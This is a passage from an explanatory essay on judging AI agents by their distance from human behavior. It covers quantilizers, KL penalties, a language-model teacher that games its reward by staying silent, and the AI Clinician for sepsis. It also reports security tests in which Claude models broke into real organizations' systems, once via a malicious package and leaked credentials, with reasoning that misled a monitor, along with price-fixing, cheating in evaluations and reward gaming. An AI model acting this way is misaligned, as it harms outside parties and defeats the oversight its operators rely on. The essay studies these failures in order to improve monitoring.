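| q = 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 18% | 2% | 56.4 | 1 |
| q = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 82 | 5 |
| q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 50 |

The losses are 2, 10 and 100 times those of the clerks. These are the worst cases that Taylor's bound allows, and the proof is short. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, a quantilizer's probability of taking any action is at most the human probability divided by q. If no action has a negative cost, then

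quantilizer's expected cost = sum of (quantilizer's probability × cost) ≤ sum of (human probability / q × cost) = (1/q) × human expected cost

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost gets a higher expected score.

The proof uses only the limit on the likelihood ratio, so the bound applies to any agent that is never more than 1/q times as likely as people to take a given action. The records agent's largest ratio is 3, for deletions. If each kind of action is equally harmful on average whether the agent or a clerk takes it, the agent causes at most three times as much harm per action as the clerks do.

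A low KL divergence does not provide the same protection, because KL divergence is an average. It can stay low while an agent does something very rare and very harmful far more often than people would. If we assume that clerks export once in a million actions, the exporting agent has a KL divergence of 0.082, close to the records agent's 0.072, but its largest likelihood ratio is 10,000. An office that wants to limit harm should therefore look at the largest ratios too.

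Laidlaw and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which concerns the true reward. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under the trusted policy, and that the agent does nothing that the trusted policy never does:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of its rewards, and χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square-root term is 0.3. An agent that gains 0.4 on the proxy must then gain at least 0.125 on the true reward. If it gains only 0.2 on the proxy, the formula allows a true loss of up to 0.125. The office needs to know r to use the formula, but it is using a proxy because it cannot easily measure the true reward.

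### When the quantilizer bound fails

Limiting an agent's harm to a multiple of human harm is only reassuring if human harm is small. If clerks lose 20 complaints per batch, a limit of ten times that allows the agent to lose 200. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify the human distribution.

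The bound also covers only one choice at a time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the limits can multiply. Suppose a disaster needs three particular steps in a row, and clerks take each one independently 1% of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes three separate choices may take each step 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is 1,000 times as often as the clerks. Applying the limit to whole plans would bring this back down to 10 times as often, but the office would then need to know how likely clerks are to follow each whole plan.

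The assumption that costs are never negative means that the score may overstate how good an action is but does not understate it. The assumption fails if, for example, clerks who correct records one at a time also spot frauds, which the error-flag score ignores. A 0.1-quantilizer never corrects records one at a time, so it loses that benefit. Carey shows that a weaker bound still holds if there is a known limit on such hidden benefits. With no limit on hidden benefits or hidden costs, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

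Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Agents trained only on the proxy reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to video pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would beat imitation.

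Even when its assumptions hold, the bound shows only that an agent close to people cannot do much more harm than they do. An agent farther from people does not necessarily do more harm. For example, clerks merge duplicates first 9% of the time, so an agent that always merges them first has a KL divergence from the clerks of 2.4 nats, slightly more than the 2.3 nats of the 0.1-quantilizer in the table. Yet this agent loses no complaints, while the quantilizer loses an average of five per batch.

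### Distance from a learned imitation

All these calculations need the probability that a person would take each action. For anything more complicated than four ways of clearing flags, that usually means training a model to imitate people. Such a model also makes it easy to approximate a quantilizer by drawing ten plans from it and carrying out the one with the best score. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was under the model. But the limit may not hold relative to a real person's probabilities, which are the ones that matter for judging harm. Training an agent to be a quantilizer is harder, and a reply to a reader of the Forethought newsletter calls it an open problem.

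Cohen and colleagues show how much the two directions of KL divergence can differ. Developers often train language models with a penalty on KL(agent‖imitation), to keep the agent close to a model that predicts human text. They want KL(agent‖person) to be small, but training an imitation only makes KL(person‖imitation) small, and that can stay small even if the imitation sometimes does things the person never does. Suppose clerks never export records, but the imitation wrongly gives exports a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the imitation exactly. Then KL(person‖imitation) is 0.01, KL(agent‖imitation) is 0 and KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

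The paper's main theorem shows why more data may not fix the imitation, at least for an idealized imitator. This imitator considers every computable rule that a person might be following. It gives each rule a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program that expresses it, then updates the weights on the evidence. For any such rule for the clerks' behavior, there is also a modified rule that behaves identically until the archive receives its millionth record, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.

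If the modification takes Δ extra bits to write, the modified rule starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Since the archive has never had a millionth record, both rules have predicted everything in the clerks' logs equally well, and no amount of data from before the millionth record can lower the modified rule's relative weight. The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to the switch. If an agent makes the switch, its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, no matter how long it continues afterward. If Δ were 20 (unrealistically low, but easy to calculate with), the divergence would be at most about 14 nats.

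Δ is small when the event and the reward are both simple to describe. Δ also includes the code for finding a high-reward policy and a term that depends on the imitator's own predictions. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

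### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student and also served as the imitation of human text. For each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate model judged the reply's sentiment to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built it so that it could not exceed that budget.

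With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. More silent turns fit into a conversation, so the agent collected many of these half-points. The first few empty messages used much of the budget. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget trying to establish the same pattern and had moderate success, though less reliably than with 20.

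GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting conversations and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old and fairly weak judge, but its verdict is plausible because a teacher who ignores the student is unlikely to be teaching well.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human text, although within 10 nats of the model of human text. This conclusion rests on their judgment of plausibility, since nobody counted silent teachers in the training data.

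The experiment also shows that the average distance per token can mislead. A total of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers made conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, the distance per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the total distance over an episode. A monitor that reports the average distance per action could show an improvement only because the agent continued the same bad behavior for longer.

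The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is simple, but not because it is the best way to earn reward, which is the source of simplicity in the theorem. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and it proves that a high-reward policy with little divergence exists, not that training will find it. The experiment does show that an agent can use a modest divergence budget to push an ordinary language model into a pattern that people would rarely produce, and then stay there with little further divergence.

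### Overconfident imitations and a cautious alternative

Learned imitations can also make the opposite mistake. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each situation, the network predicted an average action and a spread around it. In situations the experts had never been in, the spread shrank to nearly zero, when it should have been wide because the network had no evidence about them.

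This makes the KL divergence explode. For bell-shaped distributions, it includes the term

(agent's average action − imitation's average action)² / (2 × imitation's spread²)

If the averages differ by 1, this term is 0.5 when the spread is 1 and 50 when the spread is 0.1. The monitor would then report a very large departure from human behavior in the situations where the imitation model has the least data on what humans do. Rudner and colleagues corrected this by using a different kind of model, a Gaussian process, whose spread grows with distance from the experts' data.

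That correction would not solve the problem of the silent teacher, where the imitation was too willing to believe that a person might do something odd. For that, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is deliberately pessimistic. It keeps a set of models that are all still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models of the clerks remain plausible:

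| | Read | Edit | Delete | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Model B | 66% | 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Model C | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 66% | 23% | 5% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 94%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 6% of the time. If one of the three models is true, the pessimistic probability of each action is no higher than the probability that the clerks take it. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the clerks, so limiting the first also limits the second. An agent whose divergence from the imitator must stay finite can never export records, because two plausible models give that action a probability of zero.

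However, the agent sometimes has to stop and wait for a person. Cohen and other colleagues had earlier shown that these requests become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The larger obstacle is that nobody knew a practical way to build such an imitator when the paper appeared, so it reports no experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward one. But they are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every plausible account of what the person would do.

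## When departure from human behavior signals misalignment

Suppose the records office has a good model of its clerks and finds that its agent behaves very differently. Before treating that distance as a sign of misalignment, the office has to accept three premises:

1. The reference people acted acceptably in this situation.
2. A misaligned agent would differ from them on the features the office measures.
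3. An aligned agent of the same skill would differ from them less.

Human behavior is sometimes a poor standard. Sepsis is a response to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, cites evidence that the way doctors give fluids and blood-pressure drugs for it is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. A system that treated patients differently might be avoiding that harm. But a monitor can still use people as a reference if they avoid the particular conduct it is meant to catch. A doctor who gives too much fluid is still trying to save the patient and has no reason to falsify the chart, so doctors can be a good reference for honest record-keeping even if they are a poor one for doses.

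A misaligned agent may also look normal, contrary to the second premise. When the wrong goal and the right one require the same action, which may be most of the time, the agent will do what people do. It can also do the wrong thing while appearing normal, as when agents that invented data followed the same steps as honest workers. The best reply is that if an agent's conduct and its consequences both match those of acceptable clerks, it has not yet done more harm than they do. So the premise holds for some set of features, though perhaps not the set the office chose, and it offers no protection against an agent that has not yet had a chance to do harm.

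The third premise requires comparing the agent with an equally skilled one known to be aligned. The office can rarely do this, because if it had such an agent, it would use that one instead. It can substitute an earlier approved version, a rival developer's model, or another copy of the same model that sees the evidence without the history of the run, but none of these is certain to be aligned. The office can also choose features that skill should not affect. For example, a clerk may well delete more duplicates because of greater skill, but that would not explain opening the payroll files.

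### How skill weakens the evidence

The second and third premises together are a claim about a likelihood ratio:

odds of misalignment after a deviation = odds before × (share of misaligned runs that deviate / share of aligned runs that deviate)

A run deviates when its distance from human behavior exceeds the limit the office has set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of misaligned runs deviate and 5% of aligned runs do. A deviation then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 12. If the odds were 1 to 20 before the deviation, they are 12 to 20 after it, and the probability of misalignment rises from about 5% to 38%.

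Now suppose the agents become more skillful and half of the aligned runs deviate, because aligned agents have found methods that no clerk uses. The same deviation multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability stays below 6%. (If misalignment is much rarer than 1 in 21 runs, as it may be, both probabilities are lower.)

| Aligned runs that deviate | A deviation multiplies the odds by | No deviation multiplies the odds by |
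|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In the last row, behaving like a clerk is weak evidence of misalignment. This could happen if nearly all aligned agents adopt a better method while some misaligned ones keep using the old one. Like high skill, low skill raises the aligned agents' deviation rate, because agents that get stuck also stop behaving like people.

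Collecting more deviations helps less than it might seem. It takes 14 independent deviations with a ratio of 1.2 to match one with a ratio of 12. A skillful agent's deviations are also seldom independent, because a single new method changes every step that uses it. If the records agent merges duplicates in a way no clerk does, it will do so 400 times in a night, and the office will learn little more from all 400 departures than from the first.

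A narrower feature works better. Suppose the office ignores overall distance and flags only runs that delete a record with no other copy. If 30% of misaligned runs do this and 1% of aligned runs do, whatever the agent's skill, such a deletion is 30 times as likely in a misaligned run as in an aligned one. The office would miss more misaligned runs than before, but each alarm would be much stronger evidence of misalignment.

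### Move 37

The best-known example of a sound departure from human behavior comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing its 37th move in the second game at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought at first that the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

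If AlphaGo was nearly certain to play the move, the move provides about 9.2 nats of evidence that the player was not human, more than 100 times the records agent's per-action divergence from the clerks. But it provides almost no evidence of misalignment, because a version of AlphaGo trained to lose would also have played moves that people would be unlikely to play.

AlphaGo did play some bad moves of that kind. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo then made a series of strange, poor moves and lost. A monitor that measured only how improbable each move was for a human would have flagged AlphaGo's brilliant move, its blunders and Lee's winning move.

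AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. It was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network trained to imitate them, but it played far better. The third premise therefore fails for the strongest Go players, because an aligned agent of that skill plays very differently from people.

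Move 37 was easy to judge in the end because Go has two features that few jobs share. The rules define a win, which was both AlphaGo's training reward and what its developers wanted. And nothing AlphaGo did on the board could injure anyone or use up something the score didn't count.

### Treating sepsis differently from doctors

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a more typical case. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that they disagree on the right balance between the two. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* points out that a model that imitates doctors ignores whether their patients survive, whereas reinforcement learning can recommend different treatment to improve the outcome.

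The system learned from hospital records. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, it placed the patient in one of 750 states (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*), then chose among 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died, and it calculated which doses should lead to the most reward in each state.

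Komorowski and colleagues tested the resulting policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, rather than 17%.

Nobody had treated patients according to this policy, so its value had to come from patients whose doctors happened to have done something similar. The method, called importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

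weight = product over decisions of (AI's probability of the dose given / doctors' probability of the dose given)

If a doctor gives even one dose that the AI would never give, that patient's statistical weight in the evaluation falls to zero. Up to 72 hours of data in four-hour blocks can include 18 decisions per patient. If doctors and the AI agreed on each decision with an independent probability of 80%, they would agree on all 18 for 1.8% of patients, or about 1,400 of the 79,073. At 50%, the expected number of patients with full agreement is 0.3. Real decisions are not independent, and an AI policy that gives every dose some probability avoids weights of exactly zero, but the records still provide less evidence about whether the AI's advice is good as that advice differs more from what doctors do.

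The training data had gaps for the same reason. The 13,666 training patients provided at most about 246,000 four-hour blocks, an average of 13 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and doses. Doctors strongly prefer some doses, so many combinations must have had far fewer.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's. This could be because the AI's doses were better, or because these patients were less sick to begin with. The vasopressor dose was very close to the AI's 58% of the time, but doctors gave any vasopressor only 17% of the time, so at least 70% of these matches came when doctors gave none. Patients who needed no vasopressor were probably less sick.

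Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticized the AI Clinician work soon after it appeared and complained that research on machine learning in medicine had faced relatively little oversight. Komorowski and colleagues published further details of their methods in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), partly because their project connected two research communities that knew little of each other's methods. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still called the difficulty of evaluation severe for the whole field of learned sepsis treatments.

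Other learned policies have since also recommended more vasopressor than doctors give. *Smart Imitator*, which learns from imperfect clinical decisions, is one example, and it cites clinical trials that point the same way. This makes the AI Clinician's general recommendation more plausible, but does not show that its dose for a particular patient is right.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system's treatment recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. They judged the recommendations better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases each, with one of three types of advice. This experiment measured the physicians' decisions but not patient survival. *Hyper-inflammation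 and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis therapy, still calls for prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy such systems.

For the AI Clinician, the first premise is doubtful because the doctors may have been wrong, and the third can't be checked because nobody knows how far a good system would differ from them. The system's departure from what doctors do is therefore little more than a reason to test it. If its advice turns out to be bad, the likely cause will be a misleading estimate of survival rather than a hidden goal.

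### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a piece of hidden data from a fictional target. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The models were assigned to break into systems, so the useful comparison is with professional security testers, not ordinary office workers. A professional tester would also have attacked the target, but a careful one would have stopped to check after seeing signs that it belonged to a real company, and the models failed to do this.

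Anthropic reported the first three incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. It later withdrew this interpretation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In a fuller assessment, it found that the models had shown bias in their reasoning by discounting evidence that the surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

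In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. To find out whether the model had made an honest mistake, Anthropic showed the outputs it had received, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way in the original run.

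The separate copies are a clever substitute for an aligned agent of the same skill, because they have exactly the same abilities as the original model. The comparison is imperfect because only the original model had read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave it some excuse for thinking that everything was simulated.

Replays of the incident provide better evidence. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the evidence in front of it. When that evidence included signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without them. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the system wasn't real, correcting that belief should have made it attack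 less often.

This indifference had a limit. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This behavior fits recklessness better than a wish to cause harm.

Two other models did similar things for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that included hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it discovered the error. In most replays it carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A monitor comparing these models with careful human testers could have raised the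 same alarm for all three without showing whether the cause was disregard, a false assumption about permission, or a mistake about the surroundings.

Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, shows that a model can be as skilled as Mythos 5 without crossing boundaries as often. In a simulated version of the test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that tempted models to break out of their restricted environment, the rates were 59% and 0%. Anthropic warns against reading the absolute rates too literally, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and the surroundings really were simulated.

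The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. This time, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation, and a monitor should surely do the same.

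### Questions that could separate the explanations

Distance from people could not distinguish these cases, but five further questions might. The table applies them to the three main examples.

| | Move 37 | The AI Clinician | The Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an independently measured outcome improve? | Yes, AlphaGo won | Unknown | No, and outsiders bore the cost |
| Did the agent break a rule or exceed its permission? | No | No | Yes, it entered an outside company's database |
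| Did it make checking harder? | No | No | It hid nothing, but its reasoning misled a monitor |
| Does the behavior persist when gaming the measure no longer pays? | There was nothing to game | Nobody has a true measure to switch to | It persisted until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Do experts endorse it after study? | Yes | They disagree | No |

Better outcomes are the most direct evidence that a method is better, provided they are measured independently of the score the agent was trying to raise. The records office therefore cannot use the number of error flags as its measure.

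Outcomes can be too noisy to settle the matter. In the second set of sepsis records, 16.4% of patients died in the hospital. A trial would need about 21,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15.4% at the usual 5% significance level. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of treatment on an individual patient "largely unknowable" because sepsis is so complex.

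Bad conduct can also produce a good outcome. In a business simulation that Anthropic mentions, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical. Price-fixing tends to raise profits, so anyone who looked only at profits would have seen an improvement.

Looking for broken rules catches such cases if someone has written the right rule. It also remains more reliable than looking for unusual methods as agents become more skillful. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that serves as a shortcut to a goal. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, but the more capable models did not do so more often. Aligned agents use unusual methods more often as they improve, but these results give no sign that rule-breaking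 must also increase with skill.

An obvious weakness of rules is that they are incomplete. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts stated which systems the models could attack. Models can also argue their way around a rule, as one did when it reasoned that publishing a package to a registry was not really attacking the registry. And a model can break a rule without having a bad goal. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models often described it as allowed, and they may sometimes have sincerely believed that.

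Deleting logs, splitting a large transfer to stay under a reporting limit and disabling a check all make an agent harder to monitor, and a better method seldom requires them. Aligned runs should therefore rarely include such actions, so observing one should be strong evidence of misalignment (a high likelihood ratio). Their absence is much weaker evidence of alignment. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents and still judged the models misaligned.

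An agent can also become harder to check without trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Ordinary gains in skill can also make review harder, since a program that cleans up 400 records at once is harder to review than a clerk's 400 separate decisions. The office should ask whether the agent's action had any purpose besides making review harder.

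The office can also change what the agent gains from deleting records, for example by no longer rewarding it for reducing error flags and instead counting every deletion of a flagged record as an error. An agent that had been deleting complaints to improve its score should then stop, while one that had been deleting actual duplicates has reason to continue, or at least to explain why they should be removed.

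This test can wrongly flag an aligned agent, which may drop a useful practice because it takes the new score as an instruction. It can also miss a misaligned agent, which may keep using a trick because training has made it a habit. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to game its rewards, then gave it a simulated hacking task with no honest solution. The instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, but the model carried out the prohibited attack in 38% of runs, while the production models never did.

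The timing of the test also matters. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the action. An office that tested just after changing the score could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

Go experts could endorse move 37 because they could watch how the game developed and verify who had won. In sepsis treatment, the standard is expert judgment. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. This shows that doctors can overrule poor recommendations. But the optimal treatment was the one that expert raters had scored highest, so a system would have done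 badly where it knew something the raters did not and well where it shared their mistakes.

The agent's explanation may not help, since a persuasive argument can mislead an expert just as Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor. Experts would do better to judge the actions before reading the explanation.

Experts who cannot judge a whole strategy may still be able to judge parts of it. They can name results that would be unacceptable whatever the method. For example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the AI Clinician against them. Experts can also ask the agent to predict intermediate results and check whether they occur. But a strategy can avoid every known hazard and still be wrong, and an agent that understands the situation well enough to predict accurately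 may still have different goals from the office's.

Some strategies make sense only as a whole and show their results years later. With these strategies, the office has no good way to tell improvement from misalignment, so it should decide based on how much harm a mistake would do. It could let the agent reorganize a copy of the archive using a method that no archivist understands, but it should not let the agent erase the original.

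## Experiments on detecting bad policies by distance

Nobody measured how often a distance-based alarm would have been right in the sepsis or security-testing cases. Pan and colleagues built what seems to be the first benchmark for measuring this, using simulated traffic and a simulated pandemic. They could calculate the true reward in these simulations, so they knew which policies were bad.

### The car that stopped merging

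In one of the traffic tasks, a trained policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy reward measures average speed.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose. But the people in the stopped car never arrived, so the average commute got longer.

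This was one of the abrupt switches that led Pan and colleagues to propose comparing policies' actions. They saw such switches with four of the nine proxy rewards they studied. Extrapolating from the behavior of smaller networks would not have predicted the switches.

Their benchmark has five tasks, four about traffic and one about the pandemic. For each task, they trained networks of different sizes, and one of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward. They excluded ambiguous policies, which made the test easier than real monitoring would be. Of the 74 remaining policies, 10 to 23 per task, 38 were problematic.

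The trusted policy was a trained network rather than a person, and it could be very simple. In the task where average speed replaces commute time, it had one hidden layer of four units.

To score an unknown policy, the detector ran it 5 times in the traffic simulation or 32 times in the pandemic simulation. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the pandemic, it calculated how likely each policy was to choose each action in the situation the unknown policy had reached. It measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The unknown policy's score was either the mean of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

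This method needs a trusted policy that can respond to any situation. A network outputs probabilities for every situation, but recordings of clerks cover only the situations those clerks faced.

### How often the detectors were right

The table shows each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
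|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. Using the best detector for each task would give at least 71% on every task, but an operator would need to know already which policies were bad to choose it.

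Even the good results are shaky because there were so few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, and 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Changing the score of one acceptable policy could move that figure by up to 33 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies that the detector catches. In the first merging task, seven of the ten policies are problematic, so a detector that flagged every policy would score 0.824, which is also the best score that any of the three detectors achieved.

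### Acting early in a pandemic

In the pandemic task, the policy can raise, lower or maintain social-distancing rules, which have five levels of severity. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward covers public health and the economy, while the true reward also includes political cost.

The larger network tightened the rules much sooner than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low, so the network did well on health and the economy. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which was a political failing because it might cause unrest.

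A government that cared only about health and the economy would consider this policy an improvement. The policy is problematic because of a cost that does not appear in its actions, so no measure of distance between actions can detect it.

The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing on this task, while the range of the Hellinger distance did well, probably because the bad policies departed from the trusted one only briefly. For example, a bad policy might have a distance of 0.8 on 5 days out of 200 and 0.02 on the rest, while an acceptable policy has a distance of 0.05 every day. The acceptable policy looks worse by the mean (0.05 against about 0.04), but the bad policy looks much worse by the range (0.78 against 0). However, the range did worse than the mean in three of the four traffic tasks, and an operator may not know in advance whether a fault will be brief or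 constant.

What counts as a bad policy can also depend on which reward the researcher treats as the true one. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. They counted the larger networks' treatment as worse because it was more expensive, even though it was safer. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose insulin example appeared earlier, used the same simulator but made health the true reward and cost the proxy. The same treatment could therefore count as misaligned in one paper and aligned in the other, even though its distance from any given reference policy would be the same.

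### Distance as a penalty during training

Pan and colleagues suggested that developers could also build a detector into training, so that policies learn to avoid whatever it flags. Distance would then be a penalty that changes which policy training produces, rather than an alarm for checking an existing policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested distance as a penalty, using reference policies that were mostly closer to human behavior than Pan and colleagues' trusted networks. The traffic policy imitated the standard model of human driving, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The insulin policy imitated a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's designers.

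The experiments also included a simple grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it, so it collects proxy reward without watering them. The reference policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act randomly 10% of the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference. Some penalties used the distance between action choices, and others between occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations a policy reaches. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for the best version of each kind of penalty. Higher numbers are better.

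| | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

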